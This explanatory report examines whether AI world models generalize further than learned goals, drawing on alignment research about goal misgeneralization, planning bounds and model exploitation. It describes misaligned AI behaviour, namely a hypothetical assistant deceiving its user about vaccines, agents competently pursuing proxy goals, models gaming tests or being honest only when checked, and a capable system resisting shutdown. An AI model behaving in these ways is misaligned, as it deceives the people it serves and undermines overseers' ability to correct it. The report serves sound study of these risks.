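# Do world models generalize further than learned goals?

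## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An AI system that plans must predict what its actions would bring about and rank the predicted results to choose among them. It usually learns to do both in training, and both can fail in situations unlike those it trained on. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make the goals and conduct of AI systems match what their designers intend, disagree about which fails sooner. Some expect the predictions to hold up well and the ranking to hold up badly, which would leave a still-competent system pursuing something its designers never wanted. Others reply that today's large models learn human values along with everything else they learn about the world, so their values generalize at least as far as their skills.

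*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the failure with a hypothetical AI assistant that learns, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to arrange the social life of a woman called Alice, who likes to meet her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a meeting with a friend, and the assistant offers to book a table at a Thai restaurant, though it may well know that she now prefers video calls. When she asks for a video call instead, it reminds her how much she has been missing the curry. When she says that she would rather not get sick, it tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch the virus, and she gives in. The assistant is still skilled, including at persuading Alice, but it uses its skills to pursue a goal she no longer shares. Because the example is hypothetical, it shows what such a failure would look like but not how common it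 is.

### The parts of the system

The *world model* is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the system's own actions. In the assistant, it covers opening hours, Alice's tastes and her likely response to a reassurance about vaccines. The *learned goal* is whatever the trained system uses to rank outcomes, which may differ from what the designers intended. The *planner* searches for the actions whose predicted outcomes rank highest under the learned goal.

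Most of the literature uses the looser terms "capabilities" and "alignment". Capabilities include the world model, the planner and many practiced skills. Alignment includes the learned goal and also habits of conduct that may not involve ranking outcomes. In this report, the *asymmetry claim* is that world models and planning skill generalize further than learned goals do. It is narrower than general claims about capabilities and alignment, and some evidence about alignment bears on it only indirectly.

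A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it encounters later. Shah and colleagues explain why such a shift can do damage. Training picks one function from a large family by its score on the training data, but two functions may score equally well there and give different answers elsewhere. Which one training picks depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as a neural network's random starting weights. The goals "book restaurants" and "book what Alice prefers" are one such pair. A *proxy goal* is a goal that agrees with the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere.

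The feedback the assistant received was correct, since Alice was pleased with the restaurants. But both goals fit that feedback equally well, because there was no pandemic at any point during training. Shah and colleagues note that a great many facts stay fixed during any training period, such as the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries. The problem therefore differs from the more familiar one in which designers reward the wrong thing.

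### Four outcomes of a shift

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave an early and careful statement of the idea that a system could stay skilled under a shift but pursue an unintended goal. They considered trained systems that themselves search over options according to an internal objective. Training selects such a system for its results, so its internal objective may not be the one the designers scored it on. In their toy example, an agent in a maze is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. In new mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors, the agent might reliably go to the blue doors or reliably go to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that it might also fail to generalize at all.

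*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), by one of the co-authors, represents this as two axes of robustness, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". Engineers commonly treat robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working in new conditions, as one quantity. Combining the two axes gives four outcomes, applied here to the maze.

| | Goal kept | Goal lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability kept** | The agent goes to the blue door in each maze. | The agent goes efficiently to red objects: *goal misgeneralization*. |
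| **Ability lost** | The agent still ranks doors highest and gets stuck on the way: *capability misgeneralization*. | The agent gets stuck, and would head for red objects if it could find them. |

The two lower cells look much the same from the outside, and researchers tend to treat both as incompetence. But the lower left cell does have clear examples. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* pointed to robots that use search to plan toward a hand-written reward function. In unfamiliar environments, the search often fails to find a decent plan, while the reward function stays the same.

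The same agent can fall into different cells under different shifts. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, which it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot often visits the spheres in that order, and the agent learns to follow it. If the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. If they swap in a bot that always visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoids obstacles as well as before but follows the bot, even though it can observe the penalties it keeps receiving.

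That pair of tests also shows on a small scale why many researchers regard "ability kept, goal lost" as the most dangerous of the four. An agent in that world that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while one that follows the wrong bot ends far below zero. Mikulik worries about stronger systems. A sufficiently capable one might hinder attempts to shut it down, if its skills extend to situations in which people try. He suggests that, for some systems, getting confused in a new situation would be better than competently pursuing the wrong objective.

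*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned world model and a learned reward model, which scores the outcomes the world model predicts. Improving the world model should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can worsen goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong outcomes.

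The ranking of dangers assumes a capable system, because goal misgeneralization, unlike a capability failure, does more harm as the system becomes more capable. An agent that collects the wrong spheres harms nobody, while a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill someone even if its goal is correct.

### Three readings of "further"

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organization, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism. It contains the best-known wording of the claim: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." People who argue over this sentence often interpret it differently, and an experiment can support one interpretation but be irrelevant to another.

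One reading of the claim, which may be called the breadth reading, is that accurate beliefs and useful skills work in more environments than honesty or kindness do. This compares properties that a system already has. To test it, one would take a system that is skilled and honest in its training environments, place it in many new ones, and record where each property fails. Taken literally, the claim is strange, since nothing about honesty limits it to familiar environments. In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Byrnes (2025) describes the optimists' view that an AI with a robust motivation to be obedient or helpful can let that motivation guide it in a wide variety of situations. Pessimists question whether the motivation is robust in the first place, which is a question about what training produces.

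The training reading holds that ordinary training yields general ability more reliably than it yields the intended goal. This is a claim about frequencies, so testing it would require many training runs, with different data and random starting points, and a count of how many produced the general skill and how many produced the intended goal. Existing demonstrations are weak evidence for it, including the well-known one in CoinRun, a video game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level rather than to fetch the coin. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display this failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how likely it is. They would like someone to estimate what fraction of the facts that stay fixed during training lead to goal misgeneralization when changed.

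Another reading, erosion, is that growing ability itself damages the goal. Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that a system is liable to lose alignment properties as it becomes more capable. For instance, a trained readiness to accept shutdown conflicts with the fact that staying switched on helps with almost any task. To support this reading, a study would need to follow one system over time and show that it lost good conduct as its ability grew, while its training on values stayed fixed.

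Even that would leave an ambiguity, as a case from Ngo and colleagues shows. Suppose a system has learned two goals, to be honest and to make as much money as possible, and its notion of honesty differs slightly from ours. The difference doesn't matter while the system has few strategies to choose from, but among thousands, some will count as honest by its standard and not by ours, and those may well be the lucrative ones. The system's conduct then gets worse as its ability grows, as the erosion reading predicts, but its goal hasn't changed; greater ability has exposed a flaw that was already there. The distinction matters in practice because a goal that was subtly wrong from the start calls for better training, whereas a good goal that later decays calls for some way of protecting it.

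A person can accept some of the three and reject others. For example, someone could think that training usually instills the right goal and still fear erosion. Someone could also think that training regularly instills the wrong goal, and that this goal doesn't change afterward.

### The condition in the original claim

Yudkowsky's sentence applies only "once capabilities start to generalize far". Soares repeats this condition and connects it to his forecast of a "sharp left turn", a period in which an AI's abilities spread far beyond its training but its alignment does not. Neither puts a number on "far".

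The condition limits what counts as evidence. Soares says in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way, because he expects systems to do better on such measures before the turn. He might change his mind if he had a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp turn. He also concedes that most of the advance warning he expects has already arrived, so people it has not convinced are likely to stay unconvinced until it is too late.

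Byrnes thought that the models available to the public in early 2025 did not yet learn in the open-ended way the claim is about, because they could not permanently revise their knowledge as a person does on spotting a mistake. He concluded that the dispute over what happens once models do learn this way was still untested. A commenter replied that if progress is continuous, a sudden failure of alignment with no earlier signs would be surprising. Byrnes's judgment applies to the models of that date and has to be reassessed for later ones. His argument gives more reason to discount evidence from current models when judging the erosion reading than when judging the training reading, because researchers can already measure how often ordinary training instills the intended goal, in systems of any strength. A critic may still doubt that the results carry over to stronger systems.

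### Comparing what survives a shift

To set ability and alignment side by side, one can apply a single shift to a system and ask what share of each is left. Let A be the system's score on a test of ability and C its score on a test of intended conduct. Then:

retained ability = A after the shift ÷ A before it

retained alignment = C after the shift ÷ C before it

Suppose an assistant completes 80 of 100 office tasks and declines 90 of 100 harmful requests. When the language changes, it completes 72 and declines 45. It has retained 90% of its ability and 50% of its alignment, which is the pattern the asymmetry claim predicts.

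If guessing earns points on a test, the score expected from guessing has to be subtracted before calculating the percentage retained. On a four-option quiz, a fall from 85% to 55% looks like 65% retained, but subtracting 25% for guessing leaves 30 out of 60, or half. The ability test also must not depend on the goal. An agent that now runs to red objects scores zero at reaching doors, but that score doesn't measure how well it navigates. A fair test would check whether it still reaches any target efficiently. The two tests may also differ in difficulty, so a small gap between the percentages means little. Mikulik admitted that his two axes didn't correspond to any obvious measurable quantities.

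Even if the gap is large and the tests are fair, lower retained alignment does not show that the system has a different goal. The assistant may have lacked the skill to recognize the harmful requests in the new language, or training may never have taught it the conduct in question. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT as only a possible example of a system with a different goal. OpenAI trained this language model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed tips on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to provide information even when doing so is harmful. But OpenAI had told its raters during training to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of that answer, in which case the model was doing what its training rewarded.

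Alternatively, the system may have no goal to change. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system actually uses in its search from the objective that its behavior suggests to an observer. Even a bottle cap has an objective of the second kind, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues avoid this difficulty by calling a system's behavior consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing some task well, whether or not the system represents that goal internally. This definition makes goal misgeneralization easier to identify in experiments, but finding it in this sense does not show what is happening inside the system.

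Some of these explanations can be tested. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning or a better prompt quickly gets it to perform well, so if light tuning restores the intended behavior, incompetence was probably not the cause. William_S, a reader of Mikulik's post, suggested inferring from the shifted behavior what reward the system seems to pursue, training a fresh system until it does equally well by that reward, and using the number of training steps as a measure of the original's competence. The first step is the weak point. As came up in the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, ability and goal can't be separated from behavior alone without further assumptions, since a flawed planner with the right goal and a perfect planner with an odd one can act identically. The same problem applies to findings of *high* retained alignment because, as Yudkowsky points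 out in his list for MIRI, a system with the wrong goal could behave well on purpose.

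## How a planning agent combines a world model with a goal

### One planning step

Some agents keep the world model and the learned goal in separate components, which makes it easy to see how the two work together. Ngo and colleagues use the example of PlaNet, a 2018 agent that learns three models. The first estimates the current state of the environment from what the agent has seen and done so far. The second is a transition model, which is PlaNet's world model and predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The third is a reward model, which scores states.

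At every time step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions over a fixed stretch of the future. The transition model predicts a trajectory for each sequence, and the reward model estimates the total reward along it. The planner uses these totals to refine its search. Written as a formula, it looks for the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ that maximize

E[ R̂(s₀, a₀) + γ R̂(s₁, a₁) + γ² R̂(s₂, a₂) + … + γⁿ R̂(sₙ, aₙ) ]

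with each next state sₖ₊₁ drawn from T̂(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ).

Here s₀ is the current state, sₖ is the state k steps later, and aₖ is the action the agent would take there. n sets how far ahead the planner looks. T̂ is the learned transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, and R̂ is the learned reward. The hats distinguish these learned quantities from the true T and R. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the expected value, the average over all trajectories that T̂ allows, weighted by their probability. The predictions come entirely from T̂ and the preferences entirely from R̂, and the planner combines them only in this sum.

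Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the planner compares two plans. Plan A scores 0.6 immediately. Plan B scores nothing for two steps, then has an 80% chance of scoring 0.9, so it is worth 0.9² × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.58. The planner picks A. It would pick B if the world model put the chance at 90%, making B worth about 0.66, or if the reward model scored B's outcome at 1, making B worth about 0.65. A small error in either model can therefore change what the agent does.

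### What an error in either part can cost

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how far such errors can mislead an agent about the value of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it with its constants. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between a policy's predicted value and its true value is at most

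ρ / (1 − γ) + γτ / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ρ is the largest error in the reward the agent expects in any state, and τ is the largest error in its predicted probabilities for the next state, summed over all possible next states. If a model's worst prediction gives one next state a percentage point too much probability and another a percentage point too little, then τ = 0.02, and τ/2 is the share of probability it has misplaced.

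The first term is the discounted sum of a reward error of ρ at every step. The second is larger because a wrong prediction puts the agent on the wrong path, where it may lose all the reward still to come, and this can happen at every step. At γ = 0.99, a policy's value can't exceed 100. A reward error of 0.01 contributes at most 1 to the gap, while misplacing 1% of the probability contributes up to 99.

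That last figure is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr point out that the classic proof lets a model misplace fresh probability at every step until it has misplaced more than there is. They track how much the true and predicted futures still overlap and obtain a smaller bound:

1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ρ) / (1 − γ(1 − τ/2))

This brings the 99 down to about 50. They also construct a pair of environments that reaches this bound, so no smaller bound is possible. They show that an agent following the best policy according to its learned model loses at most twice the bound, compared with the best policy in the real environment.

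An error in the world model does more harm than a similar-sized error in the goal. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same conclusion from the classic bound, in which the damage from transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and reward errors are less severe. This mathematics does not support the claim that world models generalize further than goals. Both the transition error τ and the reward error ρ enter the bound, so if goals do generalize worse, the reason must be that ρ grows faster than τ in unfamiliar situations, or that something later corrects τ but not ρ.

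Applying the bound to alignment requires taking the "true" reward to be what the designers intended. The assistant that booked restaurants for Alice had a small ρ before the pandemic and a large one during it, although the assistant itself had not changed. At the extreme of ρ = 1, Lobel and Parr's bound allows the agent to lose everything, however accurate its world model is.

In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) measured how fast errors in predicting rewards and state transitions shrink with more data. They built a synthetic control task and trained one network to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. According to their fitted curves, ten times as much data cuts the reward error by about 89% but the transition error by only about 22%. They suggest the reward error falls faster because a reward is a single number, while a state consists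 of many. They tested both networks on fresh data from the same environment, so the result doesn't show how well either network generalizes to new conditions.

Timor and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of reward error. Random noise averages out when an agent learns from enough trajectories, but a systematic bias keeps pushing the policy in the same wrong direction no matter how many trajectories the agent uses. A proxy goal produces a systematic bias as soon as it diverges from the intended goal.

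### A better world model in the service of a wrong goal

Ngo and colleagues argue that better predictions can help an agent with a biased reward model reach the wrong outcomes. They conclude that work that would normally improve generalization may not help such an agent, or may make it worse.

An invented example, loosely based on the CoinRun game, illustrates this with numbers. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand wall, and the agent learned the goal "reach the right wall" instead of "get the coin". After training, the coin is placed off the route to the wall. The agent must pass three obstacles to reach the wall, and it passes each with probability q, which rises as its world model improves. If it fails at any obstacle, it wanders and finds the coin 20% of the time. It therefore reaches the wall with probability q³ and finds the coin with probability 0.2 × (1 − q³).

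| q | Reaches the wall | Finds the coin when it lies off the route | Finds the coin when it lies at the wall, as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.300 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.054 | 0.783 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.006 | 0.976 |

The clumsy agent finds the displaced coin about thirty times as often as the skilled one, because an agent finds it there only when it fails to reach its own goal. The last column shows why the designers might not notice. In training levels, every improvement to the world model looks like progress toward the coin. That column assumes that an agent that fails in a training level also stumbles on the coin 20% of the time. By the previous section's measure of retained alignment, the agent keeps 58% of its success with the coin at q = 0.5 and less than 1% at q = 0.99, although its goal is the same in both cases.

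The effect of a better world model depends on the assumptions. If a wandering agent never found the coin, a better model could not make it collect fewer coins. If the agent had learned to pursue the coin, a better model would help it get there. Ngo and colleagues therefore say only that a better transition model *could* increase goal misgeneralization. The amount of harm depends on how much the agent's failures used to prevent, which might be quite a lot in the real world. For example, an assistant too clumsy to persuade Alice to eat out would have left her at home.

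However, an agent's competence helps its designers detect a wrong goal. If the agent goes past the coin to the wall in 97% of new levels, the error is easy to spot, provided that someone runs those levels before the error can cause harm.

### Planners also exploit errors in the world model

Errors in the world model can make plans fail, and a planner makes this worse because it searches for plans that score well, and a plan can score well because the model is wrong about it. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. Planners exploit errors in a learned reward model in the same way. *Learning Dynamics Model in Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating the Long Term Future* (2019) describes how this happens. The planner causes a distribution shift by proposing actions unlike those in the training data. These actions lead to states the model predicts poorly, and a plan that looks good there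 fails in reality.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small controller to play the video game Doom, where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They trained it entirely inside a learned model of the game. In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that, in some runs, kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. These tricks worked in the neural network that imitated the game, but they wouldn't necessarily work in the game itself.

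In *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper, Ha and Schmidhuber varied how much randomness the learned model put into its predictions. With very little randomness, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Controllers trained at that setting usually got a perfect 2,100 inside the model, but in the real game they did worse than a player that moves at random, which averages 210. More randomness made exploits harder to find, though too much made the imagined game too hard to learn anything from.

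The controller's goal was to survive, which is what Ha and Schmidhuber wanted. So the world model failed while the goal remained the intended one, the reverse of what the asymmetry claim predicts.

A planner can exploit a learned model's errors even when the model gets the same event right in ordinary movements, so the problem seen in Doom is harder to dismiss as the result of a bad model. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compares a planner's results under learned models and under the true simulator, using a hand-written reward. In one task, the planner had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The learned model predicted the collision between ball and cup correctly for ordinary movements, but the planner found a sequence of actions for which the model missed the collision, and tried to pull the ball in through the bottom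 of the cup. In a harder task with a simulated humanoid, where the learned models were poor to begin with, the planner found actions that let the figure float in midair.

Lutter and colleagues also found that a model's prediction error is a poor guide to how well an agent will plan with it. When they trained models to predict over longer stretches, prediction error kept falling, but in two of the tasks the planner's reward eventually fell too. A fair test of the asymmetry claim therefore has to include the planner, because a world model may predict well in new situations and still fail once a planner searches it for high-scoring plans.

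*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range. The exceptions are models that put all policies in the correct order and cases in which all policies are worth the same. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem.

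However, the proof shows only that a wrong ranking exists. The mistake may be tiny, and the planner may never come across it. The paper also derives a condition under which no such mistake can exceed a chosen tolerance. In its simpler form, the condition requires the effective horizon to stay below the square root of the ratio of the tolerance to the largest share of misplaced probability. An agent that plans ten times as far ahead therefore needs a model a hundred times as accurate to keep the same guarantee.

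Short horizons do seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns on a task in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The paper attributes this to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at each step, which gives the agent a chance to recover from a bad prediction. The comparison covers only one task, and the paper acknowledges that models of other environments may be less accurate.

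Other remedies change the model or the plans. Engineers can average over several separately trained models, so that a bad plan scores well only if most of them overrate it. They can also collect more real data wherever a planner has exploited the model and retrain the model on it, as *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that generate a future state and then plan toward it. Most of them treated the states they generated as reachable, even impossible ones. Adding a component that learned to reject impossible targets improved several kinds of agent considerably.

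### Whether it helps to learn the parts separately

In a comment on Soares's post, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy contrasts model-based AI with evolution, Soares's main analogy. Evolution selects whole patterns of behavior by their results, while a model-based AI selects a world model, a reward function and a plan separately. Kosoy thinks this separation by itself makes alignment generalize better, "but not nearly enough to solve the problem".

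Kosoy expects planning to cause the least trouble. It depends on computing power rather than training data, because the AI can try out a plan on any situation its world model can represent. The reward function is much harder to get right, because what people want is complex and the data about it may contain systematic errors. Kosoy proposes having the AI learn the user's preferences directly. She says MIRI considers this harder than its own preferred approach, which is to give the AI a narrow task and make it accept correction.

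The world model at first looks easier than the reward function, she writes, for two reasons that she then qualifies. The true laws of the world are probably simple, but an agent that treats itself as standing outside the world also needs rules that link the world to its own observations, which make the true model less simple. Reality can refute a false model, but the model may be wrong in only a few special places, where the mistakes have a large impact.

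That second qualification weakens what she says about plans. If an agent checks its plans against a world model that is wrong in a few places, the check will pass plans that exploit those mistakes, as it did with the ball and the cup. The check can therefore catch errors in planning but not errors in the model. Kosoy hopes her formal theory will deal with the world model's remaining problems, but she describes it as unfinished.

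Another commenter objected to the contrast with evolution, arguing that evolution never selected people's decisions, only brains that learn during a lifetime. Kosoy replied that by behavior she meant everything an organism does, including how it learns. Evolution selected genes by reproductive success, with no separate test of the accuracy of the world models that the resulting minds built. Her argument therefore applies to AI systems only to the extent that their training, unlike evolution, treats the world model and the goal separately.

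Even when an agent's world model and goal are separate parts, they are not fully independent. Lutter and colleagues note that one could in principle keep the world model and swap in a new reward. But agents usually learn their world model from data they collected while pursuing a particular reward, so the model is accurate mainly in the situations that reward led them into. If an engineer then replaces a bad goal with a good one, the agent may not predict well enough to pursue the new goal.

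### Networks with no separate goal component

Many systems don't consult a reward model when they act. A single network turns observations into actions or words. Ngo and colleagues expect advanced AI to come from training of this kind, and they use PlaNet mainly to build intuition. They argue that a single network could still plan toward goals if it learned to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and internal activity. By their definition, a network plans toward goals if it consistently selects its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. They consider it an open question how far existing networks of this kind do that.

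Without separate components, nobody can read off ρ and τ, because the network has no output labeled "reward" to compare with what the designers intended. The argument about better world models also becomes less certain, because it depends on engineers improving the predictions while the goal stays fixed. In a single network, the same training step can change both. Better predictions might come with a better goal, a worse one or the same one, and the planning formula doesn't show which.

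It also becomes harder to tell from an agent's behavior whether its world model or its goal is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would cause the same reversal in an agent that predicts perfectly. The Doom controller that walks into real fireballs could have the goal of surviving and a wrong model of the monsters, or an accurate model and the goal of being hit.

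The reverse doesn't always hold, which makes a test possible. In one of the paper's examples, the reward depends only on which of two actions the agent takes, whatever happens next. An agent with the right goal would prefer the right action however badly it predicted the consequences. If an agent consistently prefers the wrong action and its planner works, its goal must be wrong.

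## The argument that experience corrects beliefs but not goals

Alignment researchers who expect errors in a goal to outlast errors in a world model usually argue that experience shows an agent where its beliefs are false, so it can correct them, but doesn't show it where its goal departs from what the designers wanted. The mathematics of planning gives no reason to expect goal errors to last longer.

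Yudkowsky writes in his list for MIRI, "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." In training, a network that predicts badly has a high *loss*, the number that measures its errors on the training data. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, then corrects the fault, and it corrects faulty ways of forming beliefs too. But a goal that suits the training cases adds no loss, even if it would rank outcomes wrongly in other cases, so gradient descent doesn't change it. Yudkowsky adds that a question such as what the environment is really like has close to a single answer. Goals have no such answer, and an agent could hold any of a great many goals, reflect on it, and find no reason of its own to change it.

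Soares describes general ability as an attractor, meaning that many different courses of training lead to it, because they all teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. This attractor doesn't determine what the agent uses its ability for. He sees no comparably strong attractor that would draw the agent's goal toward the one its designers prefer.

With some later additions, the argument has five premises. Three concern training:

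1. Training penalizes false predictions, but it doesn't penalize a goal that fits every training case and goes wrong elsewhere.
2. Nearly any training task, even a badly built one, rewards general ability, whereas only accurate feedback about people's wishes rewards the intended goal.
3. General ability has a shorter description than the intended goal, and training favors short descriptions.

Two concern what the agent learns later, from its own experience:

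4. A capable agent notices its remaining errors of fact, because they spoil its plans, and repairs them.
5. The agent judges its desires by the desires it already has, so nothing pulls a slightly wrong goal back toward the intended one.

The premises about training support the training reading of the asymmetry claim, according to which ordinary training produces general ability more reliably than it produces the intended goal. The premises about later learning would matter even if training left equally large flaws in ability and goals. Researchers can test the premises about training on today's models, but properly testing those about later learning requires agents that keep learning after training ends.

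### What training can penalize

In the maze where every training door is red, one agent might want to get out and believe that red objects are exits, while another might know what an exit is but want to reach red objects. The false belief and the wrong goal both fit every training case, so training corrects the belief no more than it corrects the goal. Yudkowsky's comparison is uneven because it pairs a false belief that has already failed a test with a wrong goal that has not yet been tested.

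In a new maze, where the doors are blue and a red bucket stands in a corner, both agents walk to the bucket. The agent with the false belief expects to be outside but finds itself still in the maze. The agent with the wrong goal ends up at the bucket, as it predicted, and has what it wanted. A wrong goal therefore may never cause a failed prediction. But this difference appears only once the situation has changed, so the conclusion that training corrects beliefs better than goals also requires a claim about how much training tests each one. Every word of text and every frame of video tests a network's predictions without extra work, while somebody has to produce each test of its goal. Data about the world is cheaper and more plentiful than data about what people want, which is a practical reason to expect training to check beliefs more thoroughly.

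Critics answer that training corrects conduct too. Developers compute a loss from people's ratings as well as from text, and they work hard to collect examples of safe behavior because they already care about deception and harm far less serious than catastrophe. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an essay that goes through Yudkowsky's list item by item, rejects several of his claims but does not dispute the one about reality hitting back. In the comments, however, a reader points out that current models are less likely than earlier ones to make software pass its tests by deleting the tests. The reader takes this as a sign that developers can shift a model's preferences from the appearance of results toward real results.

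*Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from the AI company Anthropic, measures how well further training repairs known faults. Six experienced safety researchers proposed methods that closed, on average, 20% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks the methods trained against. Anthropic's model Claude, working under the same rules, averaged 85%. These results are good evidence that feedback can repair a failure somebody has found and turned into a benchmark, but they provide little evidence about failures nobody has found, which are the ones Yudkowsky has in mind.

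One way to reduce such failures is to train models on decisions that ordinary data leaves out, such as whether to evade human control or how to run the world if the chance arises. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests this approach, but warns that it could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. Developers can also try to get more out of each example. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, models generalize better from alignment training if they first learn the contents of their specification, the document that describes their intended conduct. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, explained to Qureshi (2026) how apparently ordinary training can unintentionally change a model's wider values and goals, sometimes for the worse.

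Ratings are also an imperfect measure of what trainers want. Suppose trainers penalize a model whenever they catch it lying. The penalty weakens whatever produced the lie, but it may leave either a model that tells the truth or one that does so only when a trainer could check, and both get the same ratings. Yudkowsky adds in his list for MIRI that people who rate answers make regular, predictable mistakes. The best explanation of their ratings includes those mistakes, so a model that learns the ratings perfectly also learns when people rate bad answers highly.

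Some researchers object to treating the rating as the trained system's goal. A rating changes the network's weights during training, and its effect depends on which habits of thought that change strengthens. People's brains also learn from a reward signal, but maximizing it isn't most people's main goal. The usual reply is that a powerful enough training process would find systems that do pursue high ratings, because those systems would score best. Researchers still disagree about how powerful gradient descent is in this sense.

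Designers could also try to notice when the ratings go wrong and improve them, but the final feedback would then be their own judgment, which has its own faults. What people say they want, what they choose, how they feel at the time and what they say in hindsight often disagree. These disagreements may matter less than they seem to, because many concern borderline cases. People reliably say they don't want to be killed, provided they understand that the plan they are judging would kill them. AI assistants could help them understand the plan, for instance by arguing for and against it. That works only if deception in such a plan is easier to expose than to carry out, and people who try to expose deception don't always succeed.

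### Why badly built training still produces ability

Real training contains wrong labels, software bugs and shortcuts that the designers didn't anticipate. If engineers want a model to memorize weather records but load the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will be poor at recalling weather records, but it will still gain knowledge. If a video game is much harder than planned because the model can send only one tiny piece of text per frame, the model will learn the game slowly but still get some practice at staying on track over a long session. Even a model that cheats an automatic math checker may become more capable, if the checker is good enough that cheating takes skill.

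Experience does not correct mistakes in teaching a goal in the same way. If raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, a model whose goal is to please them will outscore one whose goal is to be honest. A model with something like human empathy might use part of its reasoning to consider whether solving ten million calculus problems is a good use of its time, and so score lower than a model with a stranger motive that just solves them. The trainers may not even recognize the behavior they would want on reflection, because a well-motivated AI would sometimes tell them things they'd rather not hear.

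Unlike Alice's assistant, which received correct feedback, the models in these cases received wrong feedback and learned the wrong goal without any distribution shift. These cases give a reason to expect training to produce bad goals, as the training reading requires, but they aren't examples of a good goal that failed to carry over.

The comparison also sets general ability against one particular goal. Loading the wrong encyclopedia can keep a model from learning the particular skill the engineers wanted, much as biased ratings can keep it from learning the particular goal. The premise therefore holds only if no form of good conduct is as general as general ability, and following instructions plausibly is. Large language models needed billions of words to learn language, but then only thousands of human ratings to learn to apply that ability to a task. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost millions of dollars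 to train, while adapting it to write summaries cost thousands.

One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* goes further, recalling that early training in following instructions simply generalized. There was some chance that reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success, would do the same for skills, but the commenter judges from OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 that it did not. If that impression is right, instruction-following generalized further than trained skills, the opposite of what the asymmetry claim predicts. This is only one person's impression, though, and nobody in the discussion offered a measurement to check it against.

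The same discussion includes a challenge to the idea that nearly any training makes a model more able in general. According to the essay, AI companies spend billions of dollars on reinforcement-learning tasks for particular fields, and training on one field's tasks improves a model much faster in that field than in others, with some spillover. The essay's defender asks why, if the gains spread readily, companies don't just train on mathematics, where problems are easy to generate, and wait for the models to become good lawyers and software engineers.

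An opponent replies that a model trained only on mathematics would overfit, learning the quirks of its exercises, and would stop improving even at mathematics. The opponent adds that companies need varied tasks to make progress on any one of them, and that each new generation of models improves broadly. Another reader cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects reinforcement learning to generalize as models train on more kinds of tasks, just as text prediction did between GPT-1 and GPT-2.

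The participants assume that the companies have measured how much training on software helps with other work, but none of them had the figures. On either account, a single badly built task improves general ability less than the weather-records story suggests. The premise is more plausible if it is about a large and varied mixture of tasks, which is what companies train on.

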